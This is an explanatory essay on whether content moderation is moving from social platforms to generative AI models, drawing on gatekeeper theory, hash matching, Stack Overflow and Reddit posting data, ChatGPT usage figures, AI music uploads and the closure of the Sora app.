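# The shift of content moderation from distribution platforms to generative models

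## What is a moderation chokepoint, and why has it been the platform?

Content moderation is the practice of checking what people post on an online service against the law and the service's own rules, and acting on violations. For about two decades, most of this work has fallen to distribution platforms such as social networks, video sites and music services, where some people post material and others find it. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, may change this. People who can generate a picture have less need to look for one that someone else posted, and platform moderators never see a picture that stays on its maker's phone. The power to refuse harmful material may then pass to the companies that run generative models, to the people who publish models for others to download, to device makers, app stores and payment firms, or in some cases to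 nobody.

### From upload to audience

When someone posts a photograph to a social network, the company's software can compare it with lists of images that experts have already judged illegal, and block it before anyone else sees it. If the photograph passes, the company hosts it, which means that it keeps a copy and sends that copy to whoever asks. The company can delete the copy at any time, perhaps because another user complains or because a classifier (a program that sorts material into categories such as permitted and forbidden) flags it. A recommender system then picks which posts appear in each person's feed, and in what order. The company can leave the photograph up but rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it, which moderators call demotion. It can also suspend or close the person's account.

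The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, counts all of these steps as moderation. Its definition, quoted in full in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), includes any measure that affects whether people can find, see or reach the material, as well as cutting off a poster's income from it. The definition covers only material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users. An AI-generated image fits that wording awkwardly, since the company's model produces it from a user's prompt.

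### Matching against known images

The check at upload depends on hash matching. A hash is a string of letters and numbers that an algorithm computes from a file and that identifies it like a fingerprint. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its staff review each suspect image and add the hashes of those they judge criminal to a list. A platform that subscribes computes the hash of every upload and looks for it on the list, without anyone having to share the image itself. IWF's *All-time hash data* puts the list at 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, with 54 subscribing members that year. Smaller platforms used a separate tool to check about 12.6 million files against the list in 2025, and IWF's *Image Intercept* records 16,339 confirmed matches, roughly one file in 770.

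Changing one pixel of an image changes its entire ordinary hash, so a cropped copy goes undetected. *Separating fact from fiction*, by the IWF's chief technology officer (Sexton, 2026), describes the remedy, perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints and so recognises cropped, resized or slightly altered copies. PhotoDNA, the best-known system of this kind, is designed specifically to catch abuse images that keep reappearing.

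The same method now helps adults whose intimate pictures others share without consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII). At StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, a person hashes a picture on their own device and sends only the hash, and participating platforms then block matching images. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) lists 17 participating services, including Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and X. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, told platforms to have hash matching for intimate images, including AI-generated ones, in place by 30 September 2026, or to prove that they curb the images equally well by other means.

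The present system relies heavily on matching. Tech Coalition, an industry body, credits it in *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* with the vast majority of the CSAM reports that reach the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. But Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026) acknowledges that matching cannot identify new material, for which companies need classifiers and signals from users' behaviour. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out a similar limit for victims, who cannot register a picture they have no copy of. A freshly generated image is on no list, so matching cannot stop its first appearance, and can stop later ones only if someone reports the first.

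Platforms also cannot see everything that passes through them. When a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company cannot check it on its servers. The law can also prevent a company from scanning messages. In the EU, services' legal permission to scan private messages for CSAM lapsed on 3 April 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). Member states restored the permission in July, and it runs until 2028. Scanning remains voluntary, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal stay exempt.

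### Four tests for a chokepoint

Lawyers worked out much of the theory before social networks existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it, such as the accountant of a fraudulent firm. He called one version of this gatekeeper liability. It falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He proposed four conditions for imposing it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies to the internet. The misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties must be unable to deter it. The gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able to stop it reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoer has in the market. And legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

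*Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) explains why the internet's gatekeepers turned out to be the companies in the middle. It divides the path of data into five stages: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks between, the recipient's internet provider, and the recipient. Going after the source works badly. Individuals who see thousands of others doing the same thing carry on until someone threatens them personally. They are hard to identify and may live in another country. Record companies also had reason to hesitate because they would be suing their own customers. A company that hosts other people's files is much easier to find. It usually has its own rules as well, and Zittrain observed that American hosts almost uniformly banned illegal pornography and removed it quickly once alerted.

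American law eventually pushed in the same direction. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller, with little responsibility for what its users posted. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a rival that screened its message boards, to the stricter standard of a newspaper, so a service took on more legal risk by moderating. After online services lobbied Congress, it passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a service does not count as the publisher of what its users say. Companies could then moderate or not, largely as they chose, though section 230 does not cover copyright or federal criminal law.

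Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016), a study of how large internet companies came to enforce intellectual property rights, popularized the word "chokepoint" in this field. A mass online protest in January 2012 helped defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill, but Tusikov argues that private agreements put much of it into effect anyway. In a review also titled *Chokepoints*, Bannerman (2019) counts eight such agreements and sorts the companies by whether they can withhold payment, access through search, or a place in a market. Visa, MasterCard and PayPal, for instance, agreed to stop serving sites that sold counterfeit goods after the City of London Police raised the prospect of money-laundering charges. No court reviewed these decisions, and some affected lawful sites.

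A moderation chokepoint, then, is a point that much content or capability must pass and that meets four tests:

1. Few actors control it, so that a regulator can find them and one rule can bind them.
2. Those actors have sight of the material, or of enough of it to judge.
3. They have the power to refuse it.
4. Going round them is costly, in money, skill, quality or reach.

The tests of whether an actor can see content and refuse it restate Kraakman's requirement that gatekeepers be able to detect and prevent misconduct. The test of how difficult the actor is to bypass reflects his concern about the wrongdoer's alternatives. The test of how many actors there are draws more on the practical experience that Zittrain and Tusikov describe. Kraakman's other two conditions, on penalties and incentives, concern whether the law should force a gatekeeper to act. Each of the four tests is a matter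 of degree, and a point can pass them all and still be a bad place to put a censor.

Large platforms have passed the tests for a chokepoint fairly well. There are few of them, they hold most public posts in readable form, and they can delete what they hold. Banned users can go elsewhere, but they cannot take their audience along. Zittrain noticed in 2003 that whatever the mainstream providers expelled could move to an obscure host, which for most people was only a click away. The loss of the audience is what gives platforms their hold over anyone who wants attention, money or a public target. They have much less hold over someone who wants no audience.

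### Models, weights and adapters

A generative model produces new material that resembles the examples it was trained on. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is right. The trained weights are a file, and anyone who has that file, ordinary software and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Whoever holds that file can control its use. With a hosted model, as in ChatGPT, the weights stay on the servers of the model provider, the company that developed the model or offers it as a service. Every request and answer passes through the provider, which can filter both. With open weights, the developer publishes the file and anyone can download it. Local generation means running such a file on one's own computer or phone, so requests and answers don't pass through a company.

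An adapter is a small add-on file that lets an existing model produce something new, such as a drawing style or a particular person's face. The most common kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and retraining a table *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would mean changing a million numbers. A LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Together, *B* and *A* hold 16,000 numbers, under 2 percent as many as *W*. A hobbyist can train such a file at home and share it on a model-hosting site such as Civitai or Hugging Face.

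The difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one has a precedent in file sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose program let people copy music from one another's computers, and the firm closed. Zittrain noted a year later that the program still worked because it needed nothing from the firm. He expected that as networks lost their middlemen, aggrieved parties would ask software developers to keep the ability to alter or recall programs after release. He also saw software becoming a service that its developer could adjust remotely at any time. Downloaded weights resemble Grokster's program, while a hosted model is an adjustable service. Its provider can do what Kraakman called chaperoning, which means supervising a client closely and continuously. A platform that matches uploads against a list acts more like a bouncer.

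### One image, three routes

A man has an ordinary photograph of a former colleague and wants a fake nude picture of her. He might find one and post it on a social network. He might instead upload the photograph to a hosted model, ask it for the picture, and show the result to nobody. Or he might run an open-weights model on his home computer, perhaps with an adapter, and again show nobody.

| Route | Who could have seen it | Who could have stopped it |
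|---|---|---|
| Posted on a social network | The platform's software and staff; everyone the post reached, perhaps the woman herself | The platform, by blocking, removing or demoting the post or closing the account |
| Made privately with a hosted model | The model provider, whose servers received the photograph, the request and the result | The provider, by refusing the request, withholding the result or closing the account |
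| Made on a home computer | Nobody but the man | Nobody at the time; earlier, whoever published the weights or the adapter, and the sites that offered them |

More people can see the picture on the social network than in the other two cases, but the network's automatic defence is weaker than it looks. The picture is new, so no list contains its hash, and the woman cannot register a picture she has never seen. Someone has to notice it, or a classifier has to guess correctly. With the hosted model, only the provider can see what the man is doing. The provider is better placed than the platform to stop him, because it has the original photograph and his request, and can refuse before the false picture exists. But if the provider does nothing, nobody will complain, because the woman does not know. On the home computer, the only chances to refuse came before the man had a particular victim in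 mind, when people who knew nothing about him decided what to publish.

If the man later posts the picture he made at home, the platform has its usual chance to act. Local generation therefore bypasses the platform only for harms that are complete before anything is shared.

### The argument in premises

The claim that moderation is shifting from platforms to generative models can be set out as an argument:

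1. People increasingly generate content for themselves, where they used to find what others had posted.
2. Some harms do not depend on circulation.
3. The generator passes the four tests.
4. So control over content moves to the generator.

The measurements in *Are people generating content instead of sharing it?* bear on premise 1, which is about quantity. If that premise is false and people mostly post what they generate, platforms keep most of their moderation work. The conclusion could still hold for a narrow class of private harms if premise 2 is true, which *Which harms need an audience, and which do not?* discusses. Premise 2 is contestable because people may disagree about whether the woman in the example is wronged by a picture that only the person who generated it will ever see.

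Premise 3 looks the weakest, since "the generator" covers two very different things. A hosted model plainly gives its provider sight and the power to refuse. *How do model providers moderate what their models produce?* examines how well providers use them, and *What happens when the generator belongs to a social platform?* deals with companies that own both ends. Whether going round a provider is costly depends on how good and how easy the downloadable alternatives are, which is the business of *What control remains once a model's weights are public?* Where the generator fails the tests, some other point may pass them, and the candidates appear under *Have the sites that host models become the new moderators?* and *Can devices, app stores and web services do the controlling?*

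Even with all three premises granted, the conclusion needs someone to exercise the control. Providers may do so for their own reasons, as platforms did under section 230, or because a legislature makes them, and *Which laws now reach the generator, and do they work?* covers the second possibility. Nothing in the argument says that the move would be welcome. That depends on the price, which is the subject of *What does moderation at the generator cost in speech, privacy and accountability?*

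## Are people generating content instead of sharing it?

Programmers have made this shift with technical questions, which they used to post in public and now mostly ask a model. No one has shown a comparable decline in the sharing of pictures, music or video, and the available counts show large numbers of generated files reaching distribution platforms. Ordinary users do post less in public than they once did, but that change was well under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

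The premise is hard to test because content that people generate but don't share leaves no public trace. Researchers can count the posts on a website, pollsters can ask people about their habits, and a model provider can count the messages on its own servers. Each method covers a different part of the process from making content to sharing it.

### Programmers stopped asking in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions and vote on each other's posts. It is the clearest place to look for substitution, because the questions programmers post there are often the same ones they would ask ChatGPT.

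Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, for countries where ChatGPT is not officially available. The other two dealt with mathematics, at which the free version was then poor. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. It takes the change on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and subtracts the change on the other sites over the same weeks, so that holidays and other common shocks cancel out. As an equation:

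log(posts) = α + λ + β × treated + error

Here α is a constant for each site and λ is a constant for each week. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of the release on posting there. The equation uses logarithms, so a β of −0.288 means about a quarter fewer posts (e^−0.288 ≈ 0.75).

The 25 percent drop was the effect six months after ChatGPT's release. The average over those six months was 15 percent, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to about 40,000. The three economists treat 25 percent as a lower bound, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and used ChatGPT.

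Reading fell as well. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared Stack Overflow's traffic with a weighted combination of other popular websites that had tracked it closely before ChatGPT's release. After the release, Stack Overflow drew about a million fewer visitors a day than the combination, a loss of 12 percent. The data end in March 2023.

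Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, with weekly posts falling from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Many users also blame moderators who close questions harshly, a complaint that long predates ChatGPT and that Techzine repeats in its account of the decline. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals of new questions from Stack Overflow's own database, which help separate the old decline from the new one.

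| Year | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of new questions on the site fell about 15 percent a year. At that rate, the site would have received roughly 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. In July 2026 programmers asked 1,442 questions, 0.7 percent of the monthly peak in March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably steeper.

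Direct substitution does not explain all of the gap. Stack Overflow depends on having enough people to answer questions, and once some of them leave, the rest have less reason to stay. Moderation may also have driven away people who, before 2022, would have had nowhere better to go. But a slow decline does not become a 92 percent fall in three years without a new cause, and ChatGPT is the only candidate that fits the timing. According to Techzine, Stack Overflow says the number of questions is not a good measure. That is a fair point about the site's value, since people can still read the old answers, but it does little to show that they still post.

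Easy questions declined first. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 randomly chosen questions by difficulty, in an analysis centred on the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 percent to almost 54 percent. If these shares held for the site as a whole, the number of advanced questions still fell, from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

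This is somewhat at odds with the earlier work. Del Rio-Chanona's team found that votes on posts barely changed and that novices and experts cut back alike, whereas Burtch's team found that newer accounts left first. The measures differ, since votes show whether readers liked a post, not how hard it was. Han's data deserve more trust on what is disappearing because they cover three years, while the other two studies cover only months.

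*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) tracked users who had mainly asked questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the year after it, they asked less and answered more, and their answers came to resemble those that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. Askers accepted a smaller share of these users' answers than before. So people were generating text and then posting it to the platform, whereas the premise predicts that they would generate it instead of sharing it.

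### Reddit did not empty

If models were replacing human advice in general, we would expect a decline on Reddit, where some forums exist purely to answer questions about law, tax, medicine or broken computers. Burtch and his co-authors found no decline in its programming forums. They attribute this to "social fabric", meaning that people go there for company as well as answers.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran a stricter test in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They compared 26 advice forums with 90 hobby forums, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where posts are mostly photographs and projects that a chatbot cannot easily replace. They counted posts from December to May before and after ChatGPT's release, using the same months to control for seasonal swings. Posts to the advice forums rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby forums, with a margin of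 error from a 3.4 percent fall to a rise of about 14 percent.

The study's best check was to repeat the whole analysis at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, when a sound method should find roughly no effect. On average, it found none for the advice forums. But for forums where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as how something works or what an odd object is, it found a fall of about 18 percent a year, the same as the fall after ChatGPT's release. Anyone who looked only at the months around the release would have blamed ChatGPT for a decline that began at least five years earlier.

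Forums for grief, relationships and other personal trouble fit Ibrahim and Zaki's account less well. They had been gaining about 11 percent a year on the hobby forums, but slipped by about 2 percent after the release. Ibrahim and Zaki note that figures this low also appear at some of the earlier dates, so chance may explain the drop. Still, a real effect could most easily go undetected in this group.

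A steady number of posts could also hide people leaving if AI-written posts replaced theirs. The study checked this with software that scores how machine-like a text is, and found that the share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. That difference would have had to be about 5 points to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit, 8.3 percent. The check on replies is weaker because the better of the two detectors reliably recognised replies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but not those written by two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. The conclusion that humans still write the replies therefore holds only for AI text the detectors can recognise.

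With 26 forums, the design can reliably detect only a fall of about 14 percent or more, so it may well have missed a smaller one. The main comparison ends in May 2023, when few people used chatbots regularly. A later comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, shows advice forums up 24 percent. But early in the later period, Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began to place AI-written summaries above its search results, and either could have changed how many people came to the forums.

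The findings on Reddit and Stack Overflow are compatible. A programming question usually has an answer that either works or does not, so someone who gets that answer immediately from a model has little reason to visit a forum. But someone in a dispute with a landlord may want other people's experience and sympathy as well as legal information. The evidence for substitution is therefore strong for a narrow class of content, which gave moderators little trouble. Nobody has run a comparable study on the kinds of material that platforms remove.

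Search has changed too. PPC Land reports that in a randomised experiment with 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, Google's AI summaries cut clicks through to other websites by 39.8 percent when they appeared. In these cases people read generated text instead of something a person had published, but they had not asked for it. Google generated the summary and put it at the top of the page, so people were still using a search engine, which now wrote some of what they read.

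### Public posting was already falling

In Britain, 49 percent of adult social media users now post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). Meanwhile, 54 percent of adults use AI tools. These figures alone do not show that people are generating content instead of sharing it.

The fall in posting that Ofcom found may not mean that people are generating content instead of sharing it. Ofcom changed its survey method between the two years and calls the trends only indicative. Other answers moved by nearly the same amount. The share of people exploring new websites fell by 14 points, and the share who think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks fell by 13. Either the British public became warier about everything or the new method accounts for part of the drop. The survey also measures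 only whether people post at all, so it doesn't distinguish someone who posts daily from someone who commented once. The people Ofcom interviewed at length gave reasons unconnected with AI. They had become more careful about what they left online, and some preferred posts that disappear after a day.

American evidence suggests a cause older than generative models. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) decided an antitrust suit in the US District Court for the District of Columbia over whether Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, held a monopoly in social networking. The opinion records that Americans spend 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Users have become "far less likely to post publicly" and now share mainly by private message. The judge attributes the change first to smartphones, which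 35 percent of Americans owned in 2011 and 91 percent in 2024. In his account, once everyone had a smartphone, a group chat with a few close friends was more appealing than an announcement to a thousand acquaintances. Cheaper and faster mobile data then made it easy to watch video anywhere.

Meta had an interest in this account, because its successful defence depended on showing that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's attention. But its executives had described the same change before the trial. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said in 2022 that friends posted far more to Stories, which vanish after a day, and sent far more direct messages than they posted to the main feed, according to Social Media Today. By the end of 2025 he was writing that people had stopped sharing personal moments to the feed "years ago", as Calma's *Feed is dead* (2025) reported. Meta has since added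 a feature for this kind of sharing. MIDiA Research's *Instagram Instants hint at Meta's changing aspirations* (2026) says the feature, launched in May 2026, lets people share snapshots that followers can open only once, and that it appears on the private messaging screen.

People now spend most of the time they used to spend on friends' posts watching short videos by strangers, which the platform's recommender system selects. This is nearly the opposite of generating their own content, because they are discovering more of what others post than ever, and the platform has more control over what they see.

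The move into private messages still matters for moderation because it takes material out of public view even without AI. Moderation systems on a platform's servers already can't see a photograph in an encrypted group chat. Anyone who measures the shift from platforms to models by the decline in public posts will therefore attribute to generative AI some of the decline caused by private messaging.

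### What people generate in private

A very large number of people have access to a generative model. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its services in September 2026, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added together because they cover different periods and many of the same people. They also include everyone who opened the services, even for everyday requests such as finding a recipe.

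United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises a large study of ChatGPT conversations and finds little sign of a mass turn to private fiction. Games and role-play account for 0.4 percent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 percent. Writing accounts for 24 percent, according to Campaign Asia's report on the same study, *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. But in two-thirds of writing requests, users want ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text they already have. That leaves at most 8 percent of all messages asking for new text, which would include emails and cover letters as well as stories.

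Multimedia was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT. Its share of messages rose from 2 percent to more than 7 percent after OpenAI introduced a new image generator in April 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025). The category includes requests to analyse images as well as to create them.

Multimedia accounts for 7 percent of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, or 175 million, and games and role-play account for 0.4 percent, or 10 million. These figures count messages rather than finished works, since one picture may take several attempts and one role-play can run to hundreds of turns. They date from 2025, and ChatGPT has gained users since. They also cover only one general-purpose product. People who want an AI companion are likely to use an app built for that, and people who run models at home appear in no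 company's count. In Ofcom's survey, 12 percent of AI users, or about one British adult in fifteen, said they used the tools for conversation.

These figures don't show what people did with the output, because a study of messages doesn't track text after it leaves the chat window. Much private generation is a first step toward sharing. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a paragraph, for example, presumably means to send it to somebody. The published categories also don't separate images that a moderator would refuse from harmless ones such as birthday cards.

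GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, shows a related change. *Coding Alone*, a study from May 2026, followed individual developers and found that their output had become less closely tied to how much they took part in public exchange, such as reviewing and commenting on one another's work. They still published code but discussed it less in public, and that discussion may have moved to an AI assistant.

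### Generated files on distribution platforms

The best data on generated content that people upload comes from music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads at the June 2026 peak. Two months earlier, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put the number at 75,000 a day. These figures include only tracks that Deezer's detector recognises, so any it misses would raise the total.

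AI-generated tracks draw between 1 and 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged 85 percent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that people played their own tracks automatically to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music is less than half a percent of all streams.

The low share is a poor measure of what listeners want, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why the share is low. Other services may differ. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* quotes Deezer's chief executive as saying that 43 percent of users who arrive from other platforms already have AI tracks in their playlists, though one track among thousands would be enough to count. In a survey that Deezer ran with the polling firm Ipsos, 97 percent of respondents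 could not tell AI music from human-made music.

The uploads also do not measure people sharing their creations. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, describes the main problem as people using scripts to generate songs by the thousand and upload them in batches. Few of those 90,000 tracks are likely to be songs that people made for themselves. They are closer to spam, and they exist because a distribution platform pays by the stream. Generation has given Deezer a new moderation job, which it has handled in the traditional way, by detecting, labelling and demoting tracks.

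The evidence from art sites is older and more mixed. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) tracked uploads from January 2021 to October 2023 by a random sample of 250 artists, each with more than 2,000 followers. Uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt. Established artists tended to post less and newer ones more. Many artists were also selling NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership, and that market boomed and crashed during the same period, so it is hard to say how much image models contributed to either trend. The sample also leaves out the people the premise is about, who make pictures but have no following.

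Pixiv, a Japanese art site, hosts both human art and AI images, which creators tag as such. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that AI images did better than human ones in the middle and lower ranks of popularity but did not match the most popular human works. Human creators also left five times as many comments on human art as on AI art. At least some people who generate images evidently want an audience and look for one on a distribution platform.

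### The short life of the Sora app

OpenAI tried to build an audience for generated video from scratch with Sora, an app that combined a video generator with a feed of users' clips. The app reached the top of the American App Store soon after its launch in autumn 2025. Monthly downloads then fell from more than three million in November to about 1.1 million in February, according to estimates in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that new downloads dropped by 32 percent in December alone, usually a good month for apps. OpenAI announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026.

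Sacra's investor research piece *Why Sora failed* puts the app's monthly users at about 5 million, compared with 3 billion for Instagram and 2 billion for TikTok. It adds that people mostly watched AI videos, including the ones that spread widely, on Instagram and TikTok.

Sora's closure does not prove that people don't want to make videos. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that OpenAI dropped its plans to put video generation inside ChatGPT at the same time, which an unpopular feed alone would not explain. Video is expensive to generate, and Sora had also drawn copyright complaints. Download figures count new users, not the clips existing users were making. The closure does suggest that owning a popular generator is not enough to attract an audience. The established platforms have kept their position for content that needs viewers.

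### How much is ever published

The share of generated items that people publish would largely answer this question, but no source counts both generated and published items for the same service. Deezer can count the AI tracks it receives, but not the songs their makers generated and discarded or kept to themselves. The ChatGPT figures cover what people generate, but not how much of it they publish. Sora could have provided both counts because people made and posted clips in the same app, but the figures reported around its closure are for downloads and monthly users.

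The missing ratio matters because private generation can grow enormously without reducing the work of platforms' moderators. If only 1 percent of those 175 million multimedia messages a day ended in a picture that someone posted in public, platforms would receive 1.75 million generated images daily from a single provider, about twenty times the number of AI tracks that reach Deezer. The other 99 percent of the activity would stay private, visible only to the provider, yet the moderators would be busier than before.

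## Which harms need an audience, and which do not?

Propaganda and spam need an audience, so a distribution platform can still stop most of the damage even if a model wrote every word. A fake nude used for blackmail can do harm when only the victim has seen it, and a chatbot's advice to someone in crisis has only one reader. Persuasion is harder to classify. A chatbot can change a person's mind in private, but recent experiments suggest that the opportunity seldom arises in ordinary use.

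### Why distribution may be the bottleneck

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) that spreading a falsehood is harder than making one. Making one was already cheap, since anyone could edit a photograph or pay an artist for ten minutes' work. Getting it into people's feeds costs far more, and generative AI does not lower that cost. In their summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they describe what bad actors gain from generative AI as "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

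One example of a harm that needs an audience is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The AI-generated picture spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it.

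Language models are good at writing spear phishing emails, which are fraudulent emails written for one particular person. But mail filters also examine the sender and the link or attachment, and browsers block many of the linked pages. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and that the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse all phishing only by refusing to write email. Propaganda poses a similar problem. They cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to make people hesitant about vaccines. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output, such as in mail filters and on social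 networks.

Simon, Altay and Mercier reached a similar conclusion about misinformation from research on communication and psychology. *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) addresses fears that AI will make misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personal. They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, because those who want false stories can already find plenty. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their other answers. Better quality may not help a producer who wants to look authentic. Personalised messages still depend on targeting systems, which generative AI leaves largely unchanged, and most people pay such messages little attention.

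Later evidence has mostly supported those who thought fears of a flood of generated content were overblown. GovTech reported from a 2024 panel at the Brookings Institution think tank that data from Community Notes, which lets X users correct one another's posts, showed no "overwhelming flood" of such content. Simon and Altay still called the fears overblown in *Generative AI and elections*. The music service Deezer did receive a flood of AI tracks, but few people listened to them, partly because Deezer demotes them.

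Kapoor and Narayanan's essay also gives a reason for caution. Services such as TikTok recommend videos based on how people respond to them, with little regard for who posted them. Some synthetic videos had already drawn tens of millions of views by 2023. Generated material that people like to watch can therefore reach an audience more easily than a hoaxer with an unknown account can. But the platform's software supplies that reach, and the platform can withdraw it.

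### What platforms do with AI-made posts

If distribution is the bottleneck, platforms' rules for generated posts matter a great deal. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 27 platforms explicitly address AI-made posts.

Most of these rules extend older ones. On 25 platforms, AI-made posts must obey existing bans on content such as impersonation, scams, harassment and non-consensual intimate images. Reddit, for example, also forbids links to apps that make fake nudes of real people. Gao and colleagues point out that this approach holds the person who posts responsible, not the AI system.

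Disclosure is the next most common approach, and 18 platforms ask users to declare or label AI-made material. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube want labels on realistic material that could mislead. The art platforms Pixiv and DeviantArt focus more on who made the work. Nine platforms look for watermarks or other marks that AI tools leave in files, but this doesn't work for open models that leave none. Gao's team also cites a study in which platforms often failed to label even files that carried the marks. Thirteen platforms apply labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo describe how users can contest a wrong label.

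Five platforms restrict AI-made posts that break no other rule. Stack Overflow and Yelp ban them, and Medium does not recommend fully AI-generated articles. Stack Overflow reasons that anyone who wanted a machine's answer could have asked a machine, which fits the sharp drop in the number of questions posted there. Six platforms, most for creative work, limit what people can earn from AI-made material.

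The study covers companies' written rules, which may differ from what they enforce, and some of the rules will have changed since 2025. Unreliable detection of AI-generated content matters most for rules on labels, payments and outright bans. It matters less for fraud or harassment, because such posts break the rules whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Harm with an audience of one

Kapoor and Narayanan treat NCII and voice-cloning scams as exceptions because neither needs scale or wide distribution. In one scam, an employee wired 220,000 euros to a foreign account because he thought his boss had told him to. In another, elderly parents paid 21,000 Canadian dollars because they wrongly believed their son was in trouble. Telephone calls do not pass through social networks. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest filtering scam calls better and teaching people to recognise them.

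The evidence that fake nudes hurt the people they depict comes mostly from cases in which other people saw the pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) quotes a girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14. She felt the same shame as if the pictures were real, because "everyone is seeing my body".

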